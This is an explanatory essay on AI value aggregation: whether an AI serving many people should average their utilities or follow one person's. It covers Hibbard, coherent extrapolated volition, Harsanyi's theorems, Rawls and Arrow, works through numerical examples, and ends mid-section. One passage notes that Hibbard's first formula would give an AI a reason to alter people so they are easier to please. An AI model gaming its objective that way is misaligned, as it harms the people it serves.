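# Averaging many people's preferences or choosing one person's when building an AI's utility function

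## Background: one utility function for people who disagree

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for many people needs a ranking of outcomes, but those people will rank the outcomes differently. Its designers can combine everyone's preferences, most simply by averaging them, or adopt the preferences of one person, whom they name in advance or pick at random. The choice matters most for a system powerful enough to shape what happens to everyone, and the best-known proposals address that case.

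Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Social choice theory studies rules that turn several people's preferences into one group decision. A designer who builds one AI for many people needs both, because the group's decision has to take the form that decision theory prescribes for an individual.

### What a utility function is

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that uses it prefers the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes a robot police officer who sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. Each of the two may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes. Hibbard gives these outcomes values from 0 to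 1 and weights the victim's fate more heavily than the hitman's, so the value is 0.8 if only the hitman dies and 0.2 if only the victim does. With the probabilities he assumes, shooting has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. The hitman would presumably choose different values. If the hitman's and victim's places in the valuation are swapped, shooting scores 0.341 and holding fire 0.84, so the robot lets the hitman fire even though its beliefs are the same.

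John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's preferences can take this form exactly when they meet four conditions. The conditions concern lotteries, meaning gambles with stated chances of each outcome:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks L at least as high as K, and M at least as high as L, it ranks M at least as high as K.
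- Continuity: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.

Utility in this sense measures how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to others. It need not be happiness, and the reference entry *utility function* on the forum LessWrong warns against confusing utility theory with utilitarianism, a moral philosophy.

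The agent in Hibbard's equations predicts what will follow from each available action, scores the predicted futures with a single utility function *u*, and takes the action with the highest score. If a designer supplies two functions that favour different actions, no action maximizes both, and the designer has to add a rule for trading one off against the other. A rule that settles every conflict in a way that meets the four conditions amounts to a single utility function. If the rule leaves some conflicts open, the agent may have no way to decide between two actions. If it ranks options in a circle, the agent is vulnerable to a money pump, in which it trades A for B, trades B for C, and then pays to get A back, ending up with what it had at the start but less money.

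A person's preferences do not determine a unique utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with an example about someone who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure where Bangkok falls between the other two by offering a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the chances until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has 1, Bangkok has 3/4. But Amsterdam could just as well have 1 and Cardiff 5, which gives Bangkok 4. The second set of utilities is related to the first by *u′* = 4*u* + 1, and both yield the same choices between lotteries. In general, *au* + *b* represents the same preferences as *u* for any positive *a* and any *b*, so the zero and the unit are conventions,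 much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This freedom is harmless for one agent, but it means that two people's utilities can't be compared from their preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people might share every preference, including those over lotteries, while one regards the options as running from living hell to a dream come true and the other regards them as running from bad to quite bad.

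### Averaging, selection and the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe

Let *u*₁(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*) be the utilities that *n* people attach to an outcome *x*. A weighted sum multiplies each by a weight and adds:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Once the people's functions are on a common scale, *averaging* gives the AI their mean, so each of the *n* functions has a weight of 1/*n*. *Selection* gives the AI one person's function. If the designers fix the person in advance, that person has a weight of 1 and everybody else has 0. Averaging and fixed selection are therefore the same formula with different weights.

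*Random selection* chooses the person by a lottery in which each has a stated chance. Social choice theorists call it random dictatorship, using "dictator" as a technical term for a person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whether or not that person holds power or is cruel. Giving each person an equal chance of 1/*n* differs from giving each an equal weight of 1/*n*, because one person is drawn first and the AI then chooses for that person alone, whereas under averaging it makes one choice for everybody.

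A small example shows the difference between averaging people's preferences and choosing one person's. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a favourite option that is worthless to the other two, and a fourth option, M, is a compromise. We assume for now that their utilities are comparable.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
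| M | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

An averaging AI chooses M. Under fixed selection, the AI chooses A if Ana is selected, B if Ben is, and C if Chloe is. Under random selection with equal chances, it chooses A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and never M, because M is nobody's first choice. Before the draw, each person's expected utility is 1/3, less than half of what M would have given each of them for certain.

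M can win even if the weights are unequal. It is worth 0.7 to everybody, so it scores 0.7 whatever the weights are, while A scores exactly Ana's weight. If designers gave Ana a weight of 0.6, the AI would still choose M, the compromise. It would switch to A only if her weight passed 0.7. Fixed selection is the extreme case, in which one person has all the weight.

Averaging people's utilities combines the numbers attached to each option, but the AI then carries out one option whole, so it need not blend what people want. If A, B and C are three sites for a hospital, M need not be the point midway between them, which may be in a lake. Nor does the average always favour a compromise. If M is worth only 0.3 to each person, its average is 0.3, below the 0.33 of the other three, and an averaging AI chooses somebody's first choice. Here A, B and C tie, so the designers need a tie-break, and an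 even lottery would give exactly the same result as random selection. M has the highest average only if it is worth more than 1/3 to each person, which is also what an even lottery over the three favourites is worth to each of them. If A were worth 0.1 to Ben instead of nothing, the average would favour A outright when M is worth 0.3.

The result of averaging depends on the assumption that people's numbers are comparable. Multiplying Ana's column by ten changes none of her preferences, but A then totals 10 across the three people and M totals 7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 8.4, so the averaging AI drops the compromise and does what Ana wants. Adding a constant to her column would not change the choice, because every option's total would change by the same amount. The result therefore depends on the units of each person's scale but not on where its zero is. Fixed selection avoids this problem because Ana's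 favourite is the same on any scale.

### Hibbard's average over all humans

Hibbard's book contains a worked-out version of averaging for a very capable AI. His design has two stages. A first system only observes, and learns a model of the world that includes a model of each living person. A second system acts. To evaluate a possible future, it asks the model of each person to rate that future between 0 and 1. For young children, and others who cannot judge, it asks the model of a parent or guardian. It then takes the mean. With *D* for the set of people and |*D*| for their number, and without Hibbard's notation for histories of observation and action, the formula is:

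*U*(future) = Σ *u*_d(future) / |*D*|, summed over every person *d* in *D*

In the first version of the formula, the people who would live in a possible future rate that future. Hibbard saw that this gives the system a reason to alter people, since it could raise its score by making them easier to please. In his second version, models of people as they are now explore a simulation of the future and rate what they find.

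Hibbard concedes that no rigorous basis exists for adding different people's numbers, and relies on the 0-to-1 scale, which he likens to "one person, one vote". He argues that we must find a way to combine people's values because an AI's utility function could otherwise hold only one person's values, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator. This argument has no force for someone who would accept using a single well-chosen person's values. It also shows only that we would badly want a sound method of combination, not that one exists. It does count against random selection as well as fixed selection, since both put one person's values in control.

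The argument also leaves open how to combine people's ratings, and Hibbard considers alternatives to the plain mean. Under one, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, the AI maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off. He finds this rule politically unrealistic, because it would help only the least contented, and technically awkward when someone is inconsolable or dies. He settles on a compromise between this rule and the plain mean, in which the AI passes each person's rating through a function that rises steeply at first and then flattens, and averages the results. Raising a low rating then counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount.

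This can change the choice. In the version of the example where M is worth 0.3 to each person, the plain mean favours A, B or C, each somebody's first choice, because they average 0.33. The function *f*(*x*) = 2*x*/(1 + *x*), which has the shape Hibbard requires, leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so that average stays the same. But it raises 0.3 to 0.46, so Hibbard's preferred formula favours M, the compromise.

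### Coherent extrapolated volition

A decade earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed a less arithmetical approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Extrapolated volition extends this to what a person would want if they knew more, had more time to think and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI extrapolate the volition of all humankind, including how people would influence one another as they matured together, and act where the results cohere.

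Coherence, as he describes it, grows with the number of people who agree and the strength of their wishes, and shrinks with the number who actively disagree. He says it is not a simple majority vote, because a minor, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. This resembles a weighted sum, in which intensity also counts, but he adds an asymmetry that no plain average has. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about, and the AI should listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes".

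A second difference is that an averaging AI always has an action with the highest score, or several that tie, however much people disagree, while an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to hold back where wishes fail to cohere. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal that gives all living people equal weight, offers two examples. Nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so it should leave their pizza alone. For small matters in which someone has to decide, Arbital falls back on something close to the rules above. If two people want juice and you can carry only one kind, you should bring a kind that both like. If there is none, you should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and flip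 a coin to decide whose preference wins.

Ana, Ben and Chloe's wishes would cohere against a fifth option that killed all three of them. Their wishes plainly interfere on A, B and C. M is the hard case, because each of them ranks it second and Yudkowsky gives no formula for deciding whether a shared second choice is coherent enough to act on. He describes several of his measures as ad hoc, and he later demotes the rules about coherence to auxiliary ones, which might or might not appear in the AI's starting instructions. He writes that the purpose of those instructions is "to ask what solution we want". A large enough agreement could replace the whole procedure with another. The proposal is best read as a sketch of what a good combination should respect, whereas Hibbard's is a formula that one could in principle compute.

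*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target altogether. It disputes both that a rational agent must maximize expected utility and that an AI for many people should maximize their aggregate preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of weighing some values against others. A total of such preferences may then fail to track people's welfare, or what they would find acceptable. The paper instead proposes many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. Much less would then depend on any single utility function. But Ana, Ben and Chloe may still want different standards for the same assistant, and if they cannot agree, they need a rule for what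 happens next.

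## What is lost when one person's preferences decide

If Ana, Ben and Chloe cannot agree on what their AI should do, they could draw lots and let the winner's preferences decide. All three would do better to refuse, since an even draw is worth only 1/3 to each of them and the compromise M is worth 0.7. This is the efficiency argument for combining people's preferences. It has four premises:

- An option like M exists, which each person likes better than the draw.
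- Each person judges a lottery by its expected utility.
- The three people agree about the chances.
- The AI should not choose something if everyone prefers an available alternative.

The last premise is the *Pareto condition*. Here it applies *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

Random selection is worse than M even if we have no common scale for comparing Ana's gains with Ben's. Ana compares 0.7 with 1/3 on her own scale, and if we multiplied all her numbers by ten, she would compare 7 with 3.33 and reach the same answer.

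Making the chances unequal does not solve the problem with the draw. Suppose Ana has a chance of 0.8, and Ben and Chloe have 0.1 each. Ana now prefers the draw, which is worth 0.8 to her, to M. But all three would prefer to the draw a lottery that gives A a chance of 0.7 and M a chance of 0.3. This lottery is worth 0.91 to Ana and 0.21 each to Ben and Chloe, for whom the draw was worth only 0.1. Each person gives up a 0.1 chance of their favourite and gets a 0.3 chance of M. Such a trade is possible whenever at least two people have some chance of winning.

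The argument does not apply if the designers have already named Ana, because the AI then chooses A, and every other option is worse for her. A is therefore *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nobody can gain from a change unless somebody else loses. B and C are Pareto optimal too, so a draw always ends in a Pareto-optimal result, even though everyone would have preferred to choose M instead of holding the draw. The loss exists only before the draw (*ex ante*), because once the result is known (*ex post*), the winner would veto a switch to M.

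Someone who cares only about final results could reject the ex ante condition for this reason. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake can reject it on principle, since a lottery can give everyone the same prospects and still leave them very unequal. That objection does not support random selection here, because the draw leaves one person with 1 and two people with 0, while the compromise M leaves everyone with 0.7. The weaker premise is that an option like M exists. If M were worth only 0.3 to each person, all three would prefer the draw, and the Pareto condition would count against M.

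### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The Pareto condition has much stronger consequences for a group that also ranks lotteries in the way that decision theory requires of an individual. The economist John Harsanyi worked them out. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed three things:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the conditions of expected utility theory.
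- The group's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Harsanyi's *aggregation theorem* states that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' functions, plus or minus a constant. When an AI serves many people, the group's ranking is the one it acts on.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs very little algebra. To apply it to Ana and Ben, put each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Let *U*(*a*, *b*) be the group's utility when Ana's outcome is worth *a* to her and Ben's is worth *b* to him, scaled so that *U*(0, 0) = 0 and *U*(1, 1) = 1.

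1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana *a* and Ben *b*, and tails gives both of them 0. In the other, heads gives Ana *a* and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben *b*. Ana has a half chance of *a* in both tosses, and Ben has a half chance of *b*, so each of them is indifferent. The group must be indifferent as well.
2. The group maximizes expected utility, so ½*U*(*a*, *b*) + ½*U*(0, 0) = ½*U*(*a*, 0) + ½*U*(0, *b*). Since *U*(0, 0) is 0, it follows that *U*(*a*, *b*) = *U*(*a*, 0) + *U*(0, *b*).
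3. By the definition of her utility scale, Ana is indifferent between *a* for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise. If Ben gets 0 either way, he is indifferent too, and so is the group. Hence *U*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *U*(1, 0), and by the same reasoning *U*(0, *b*) = *b* × *U*(0, 1).
4. Call *U*(1, 0) Ana's weight, *w*_A, and *U*(0, 1) Ben's weight, *w*_B. Then *U*(*a*, *b*) = *w*_A*a* + *w*_B*b*.

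As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, the addition in the proof comes from the rule for calculating expected utility, which adds across possible outcomes, and the Pareto condition extends that addition to people. No premise states that we should add up what different people get.

The proof assumes that any result for Ana can occur with any result for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this but did not state it until 1992. Other proofs do not need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describe a condition that restores uniqueness: for each person, there must be two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Ana, Ben and Chloe's four options meet this condition. An even draw between B and C and a lottery that gives M a chance of 5/7 and A a chance of 2/7 are each worth 0.5 to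 Ben and 0.5 to Chloe. Only Ana cares which of the two the AI picks, and similar pairs exist for Ben and Chloe.

All this assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain in a chapter for an Oxford handbook that the theorem does not extend from risk to uncertainty, where people may disagree about the facts.

The theorem implies that designers cannot add a separate concern for equality by summing curved utilities, as Hibbard's formula does, without violating the Pareto condition in some cases. His formula chooses M even when M is worth only 0.3 to each of the three people, less than the 1/3 that an even draw is worth to them. If the ratings are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, all three people prefer the draw, which is also available.

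### Weights that the theorem permits

A weighted sum can still be very lopsided. Harsanyi's indifference condition even permits negative weights, so that an AI might count Ben's gains as losses. To rule these out, a designer has to add a requirement about what the AI does when people have preferences. *Weak Pareto* requires it to side with everyone when everyone strictly prefers one option. *Strong Pareto* also requires it to side with those who care when everyone else is indifferent. Four rules for Ana, Ben and Chloe show how much room is left:

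| Rule | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone counts: weights 1, 0, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana decides, Ben breaks her ties, Chloe breaks any that remain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Weak Pareto allows a dictator. If everyone strictly prefers M to some other option, so does Ana, which means an AI that follows Ana alone will never go against a unanimous strict preference. It also meets every condition of expected utility theory, since it uses Ana's function. The aggregation theorem is therefore no argument against fixed selection unless we add another premise.

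D'Aspremont and Mongin point out that strong Pareto makes every weight positive. If Ana is indifferent between two options and the others prefer one of them, the AI has to choose that one, whereas an AI that follows Ana alone has no reason to. But a positive weight can be tiny. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, A scores 0.98 and M scores 0.7, so Ana gets her way. The AI would move both Ben and Chloe from their worst outcome to their best only if Ana lost less than about 0.02 on her own scale. A mildly benevolent Ana, who helps others when she gives up almost nothing by doing so, would act in much the same way.

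Ranked tie-breaking takes everyone's preferences into account, but other people's preferences matter only when Ana is indifferent. It satisfies strong Pareto. If nobody prefers Q to P and somebody prefers P to Q, the first person in the ranking who is not indifferent must prefer P, so the rule ranks P above Q. But it violates continuity, which requires that if P ranks above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Suppose P and Q are each worth 0.5 to Ana, R is worth 0 to her, and Ben, who is next in the ranking, prefers P to Q. The rule ranks P above Q because of Ben, and Q above R because of Ana. Mixing P with any chance of R, however small, brings the value to Ana below 0.5, so the rule ranks the mixture below Q. With no chance of R, the mixture is just P, which ranks above Q. No mixture of P and R is therefore exactly as good as Q.

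An AI with this tie-breaking rule has no single utility function, and it would sacrifice everything Ben and Chloe want just to spare Ana a one-in-a-billion risk. Their preferences would rarely matter, because an AI that calculates precisely will seldom find two actions that are exactly equal for Ana. Tie-breaking technically gets round strong Pareto, but in practice it is close to fixed selection.

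### Two sources of equal weights

One way to get equal weights is to require a symmetry condition that D'Aspremont and Mongin call *anonymity*: the group is indifferent when people swap their utilities. Options A and B differ only in whether Ana or Ben gets 1, so anonymity makes them equally good, whereas the weights 0.98 and 0.01 do not. D'Aspremont and Mongin show that anonymity, strong Pareto and independence together yield the unweighted sum. They don't need to assume continuity separately, because anonymity and independence imply it. Anonymity therefore rules out the ranked tie-breakers as well as the unequal weights.

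Anonymity requires a common scale for people's utilities. Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten and dividing her weight by ten doesn't change the AI's choices, so "equal weights" has no fixed meaning until someone sets the scales. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. The economist Amartya Sen made the related objection that if the weights can change with the utility functions they multiply, the formula is not a utilitarian rule. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem for rules that must handle many different sets of utility functions, and argues that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections. In d'Aspremont and Mongin's version, people's preferences stay fixed while the numbers that represent them vary, and the same weights must apply in every case.

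Harsanyi answered that a group that meets his conditions, which include having consistent preferences, acts as if it had compared its members' gains, whether or not it has the evidence to do so. He likened this to probability, where a rational person who bets on a horse acts as if it had a definite chance of winning, even without the facts to calculate that chance. Fixed selection implies a comparison too, because an AI that follows Ana alone acts as if no gain to Ben or Chloe could outweigh any loss to her.

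His *impartial-observer theorem*, from 1953, supports equal weights with a different argument. It concerns an imaginary observer who must choose for Ana, Ben and Chloe and has an equal chance of becoming any of them, with that person's tastes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present the argument using three assumptions: the morally better option is the one this observer would prefer, the observer maximizes expected utility, and when considering life as Ana, the observer ranks prospects as Ana does.

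The last assumption means that the observer's utility for being Ana is Ana's own utility on a possibly different scale, *c*_A*u*_A + *d*_A, where *c*_A is positive. The same holds for Ben and Chloe. Since each identity has a probability of 1/3, the value of an outcome *x* to the observer is:

*V*(*x*) = ⅓[*c*_A*u*_A(*x*) + *d*_A] + ⅓[*c*_B*u*_B(*x*) + *d*_B] + ⅓[*c*_C*u*_C(*x*) + *d*_C]

The *d* terms are the same for every outcome, so they don't affect which outcome is chosen. If the three people's utilities are on a common scale, the *c* terms are equal and *V* amounts to the average.

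This argument does count against fixed selection. If the AI serves only Ana, the observer has a 1/3 chance of being Ana and getting 1, and a 2/3 chance of being someone who gets nothing. The expected utility is 1/3, against 0.7 for M. Naming Ana is efficient for people who know who they are, but the observer does not know, and so faces the same odds as someone who enters an even draw. (The observer is in fact indifferent between naming Ana and drawing lots, a result that the economist Peter Diamond found unfair.)

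The observer must still decide how being Ana with her favourite option compares with being Ben with his, so the theorem does not solve the problem of putting their preferences on a common scale. It also assumes impartiality. Ana could agree about what the observer would choose and still ask why that should matter to her, since she knows she is Ana. The theorem does not show that she would gain anything by giving up A. It gives a moral reason to designers who accept that they should not favour anyone.

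### The veil of ignorance and maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised in 1999), John Rawls also imagines people choosing without knowing who they are, but he reaches a different conclusion from Harsanyi, who had published a similar idea almost two decades earlier. Rawls's people set the basic rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides what position they will occupy. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify three differences between his thought experiment and Harsanyi's. Rawls's people stand for social classes, whereas Harsanyi's observer may turn out to be any individual. Rawls's people are also not allowed to assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy, and they follow *maximin*, so they choose the arrangement whose worst position is best.

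In the original example, the two methods agree. The worst-off person gets 0 under A, B or C and 0.7 under M, so maximin selects M. The methods disagree when the compromise is poor. If M were worth 0.01 to each person, maximin would still select it, because 0.01 is more than 0. Harsanyi's observer would prefer A, B or C, each with an expected utility of 1/3. Ana, Ben and Chloe would also prefer an even draw among A, B and C to M. Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions, and a rule that gives up a one-in-three chance of the best outcome for a certainty of almost nothing is hard to defend as a general way of handling risk.

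By the aggregation theorem, an AI that uses maximin must violate one of Harsanyi's conditions, and which one depends on how it handles lotteries. If it takes the expected value of the worst-off person's utility in each possible result, an even draw among A, B and C scores 0, so it chooses the 0.01 compromise even though everyone prefers the draw. If it calculates each person's expected utility and then takes the lowest, the draw scores 1/3. But A, B and C each score 0, so the AI ranks a mixture of three equally bad options above every one of them, which violates independence.

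Hibbard, who doubted that maximin was politically realistic, describes its technical difficulties for an AI in more detail. For example, one person might rate every possible future at 0. Under a plain average, this person has no influence on the AI, because giving every future the same rating doesn't change how the futures rank. Under maximin, every future scores 0 because of this person, so the AI has no reason to prefer a good life for everybody else to a miserable one.

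Death creates a similar problem. If the AI counts a dead person as 0, or keeps that person's last low rating, helping the living may not raise the minimum. If it leaves the dead out of the calculation, it can raise the minimum by letting the least contented person die. Hibbard's own formula also counts the dead as 0, but because it averages the ratings, the AI can still raise the score after a death by helping others.

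Some of these difficulties arise because Rawls did not design his idea for this use. He wanted principles for a society's main institutions, and he measured people's positions by what they have, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by how contented they are. A person who stays unhappy whatever happens is therefore no special obstacle to a fair constitution. Hibbard's objections are decisive only against a much cruder version of the idea, an AI that maximizes the lowest rating in each decision.

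Gustafsson and Kowalczyk dismiss Rawls's reasons for banning probabilities as spurious. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018), Moehler reads the disagreement as moral, with neither side making a mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, in which it doesn't matter who gets what, while Rawls leaves probabilities out to model people who are autonomous and owe one another reciprocity. If Moehler is right, no theorem can settle the matter, and neither can experiments on what people choose when they don't know their own position. But the dispute gives little support to selection, because Harsanyi's and Rawls's methods both rule out an AI that serves Ana alone when M is worth 0.7.

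### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorems justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen and another economist, John Weymark, objected that the theorems are about von Neumann–Morgenstern utility rather than welfare. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents how a person ranks lotteries. It may put outcomes in the same order as the person's welfare does, but a gain that is twice as large in utility need not be twice as large in welfare.

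Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two people who can either have five units of welfare each, or ten for one and none for the other. Total welfare is ten in both cases. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. The equal division then has a total utility of √5 + √5, or about 4.47, and the unequal one has √10 + 0, or about 3.16. A group that adds up utilities therefore prefers the equal division. This group is *prioritarian* about welfare, meaning it gives more importance to gains for people who have less. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with both this view and utilitarianism.

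The theorem does, however, link people's attitudes to inequality with their attitudes to risk. Someone whose utility is the square root of welfare also prefers five units for certain to an even chance of ten or nothing, and to the same degree. If Hibbard's ratings measure welfare, and people's utility follows his curve, each person prefers a certain 0.3, which has a utility of 0.46, to a 1/3 chance of 1. The draw is no longer unanimously better, and the AI is right to choose M. If people's ratings already reflect their caution about risk, applying Hibbard's curve counts that caution twice, and the conflict with the Pareto condition returns. We can't tell from the 0-to-1 scale which kind of rating we have.

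Defenders of Harsanyi can try to connect his theorem to utilitarianism by adding a premise that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, which says that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. Utility then increases linearly with welfare, and the theorem does support utilitarianism. But the premise is not very plausible on its face, because it implies that a moderately good life is exactly as good for you as an even chance of a life with twice the welfare or a life with none.

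Greaves, who calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", offers a more radical reply. She suggests that before decision theory, the word "welfare" did not refer to any one numerical quantity. People could tell which of two lives went better, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning. She compares this to the size of boxes. One box can be clearly bigger than another, but "twice as big" might mean twice the side length, surface area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi did not confuse utility with some other quantity, and he was free to define welfare precisely in terms of choices under risk.

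Other ways to put numbers on welfare also rest on assumptions. One is to ask how many years in a mediocre state would be as good as one year in a good state. This assumes that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its years. Another is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. This assumes that pleasure is all that matters and that each noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. Since none of these methods is clearly right, Greaves's claim that the word is indeterminate is at least credible.

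For an AI's designers, the objection is strongest when people differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose we could measure welfare from 0 to 1, and Ana's utility is the square root of her welfare while Ben's equals his. If both are at 0 and the AI can raise one of them to 0.25, Ana's utility would rise by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.25, so the AI helps Ana. If both are at 0.25 and it can raise one of them to 1, Ana's utility would rise by 0.5 and Ben's by 0.75, so it helps Ben. Both would gain the same welfare in each case, and the AI chooses between them by how cautious they are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude more generally that if we accept Harsanyi's premises and insist on treating equal levels of welfare alike, we must suppose that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which they find incredible.

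A designer who wants to give people what they prefer can accept this objection, because the efficiency argument and the aggregation theorem are only about preferences, but one who wants to maximize welfare needs Bernoulli's hypothesis, Greaves's reply or some other way to connect preferences to welfare. The objection doesn't favour selection in either case. If an AI follows Ana's utility function, the same gap remains between her utility and her welfare, and the AI also ignores Ben's and Chloe's welfare.

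### The separateness of persons

Rawls had a deeper complaint about adding up what different people get. He thought utilitarians reason about a whole society as if its members were parts of a single person. Someone can sensibly accept pain at the dentist's today for healthy teeth later, because the same person suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. But if Ana bears a loss so that Ben and Chloe can gain, their gain doesn't compensate her. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism doesn't take the distinction between persons seriously.

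Averaging can leave one person with nothing so that others get somewhat more. Suppose option D is worth 1 to Ben, 1 to Chloe and 0 to Ana, while option E is worth 0.6 to each of them. An averaging AI chooses D, because its average is 0.67 and E's is 0.6.

Harsanyi could answer that his argument starts from separate people. The Pareto condition makes the group's ranking depend entirely on its members' rankings, and he introduced it to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state". This is a fair answer to the charge that he treats society as something over and above its members. It's less convincing as an answer to Rawls, because Harsanyi also assumes that the group ranks lotteries as one rational individual would. Step 2 of the proof, where the addition comes in, depends on this assumption.

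One can reasonably deny that assumption for a society, which need not have a single ranking of everything that might happen. It is harder to deny for an AI that acts on one utility function, because the AI is a single agent and needs consistent preferences to make decisions. A designer can therefore accept Harsanyi's condition without believing that Ana, Ben and Chloe form a super-person. Rawls's worry then becomes a reason not to build one agent with so much control over the three of them. Building many AI systems with separate roles, as Tan and colleagues propose, is one way to avoid that.

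Another reply is that each person can have a selfish reason to accept trade-offs. Suppose the AI will choose between E and an option like D, and each of the three people is equally likely to be the one who gets nothing. D is then worth 2/3 to each of them in advance, more than E's 0.6, so each would agree to let the AI choose D even without caring about the other two. This works for a long series of decisions in which the losses fall on different people. It fails if the loser is always Ana, for instance because she belongs to a minority whose wishes conflict with everyone else's. Persuading her would again require a veil of ignorance, which she can reject.

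Designers can also make sacrifices harder to justify while still adding up people's utilities. In going from E to D, Ana loses 0.6 and Ben and Chloe gain 0.4 each, so two winners outweigh her. With the curve 2*x*/(1 + *x*), the value of E to each person rises to 0.75. Ana's loss then counts as 0.75 and each winner's gain as only 0.25, so it takes four winners to outweigh her. A curve of this kind raises the number of winners needed to justify sacrificing Ana, but enough winners can always justify it, and Rawls would say that it fails to address the problem.

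Maximin does set a limit, since no number of winners can make up for a lower minimum, but the limit also applies to trivial losses. If everyone is at 0.6, maximin forbids the AI to take 0.01 from Ana to raise a million people to 1. Few people who object to sacrificing Ana in option D would object to this smaller sacrifice. They seem to want protection against serious losses. Rawls's own theory provides it mainly through a different principle, which guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and takes priority over economic advantage. A designer could imitate this by forbidding the AI to do certain things to anyone and letting it average over the remaining options.

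Rawls's complaint applies more strongly to choosing one person's preferences than to averaging. If the designers had chosen Ben's, the AI would choose D over E because D is worth 1 to him and E is worth 0.6, and it would still choose D if Ana's loss were a hundred times greater.

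## Theorems that seem to leave only a dictator

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem allows designers to average people's utilities or to use only one person's. Several other theorems have conditions that sound mild but seem to allow only a dictator, or a lottery that picks one. Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rankings, a group of results that began in 1979 is about people who disagree on the facts, and Allan Gibbard's theorem is about people who may lie about what they want. Anyone who wants to average has to reject at least one condition of each theorem, so the case for averaging depends partly on how important the rejected conditions are.

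### Arrow's theorem

Suppose an AI learns only how Ana, Ben and Chloe rank three options. It could compare the options in pairs and side with the majority each time, but the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how this can fail:

- Ana ranks A above B, and B above C.
- Ben ranks B above C, and C above A.
- Chloe ranks C above A, and A above B.

Majority preferences can run in a circle. Among three people, two may prefer A to B, two may prefer B to C, and two may prefer C to A. An AI that followed these preferences would be open to a money pump.

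Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
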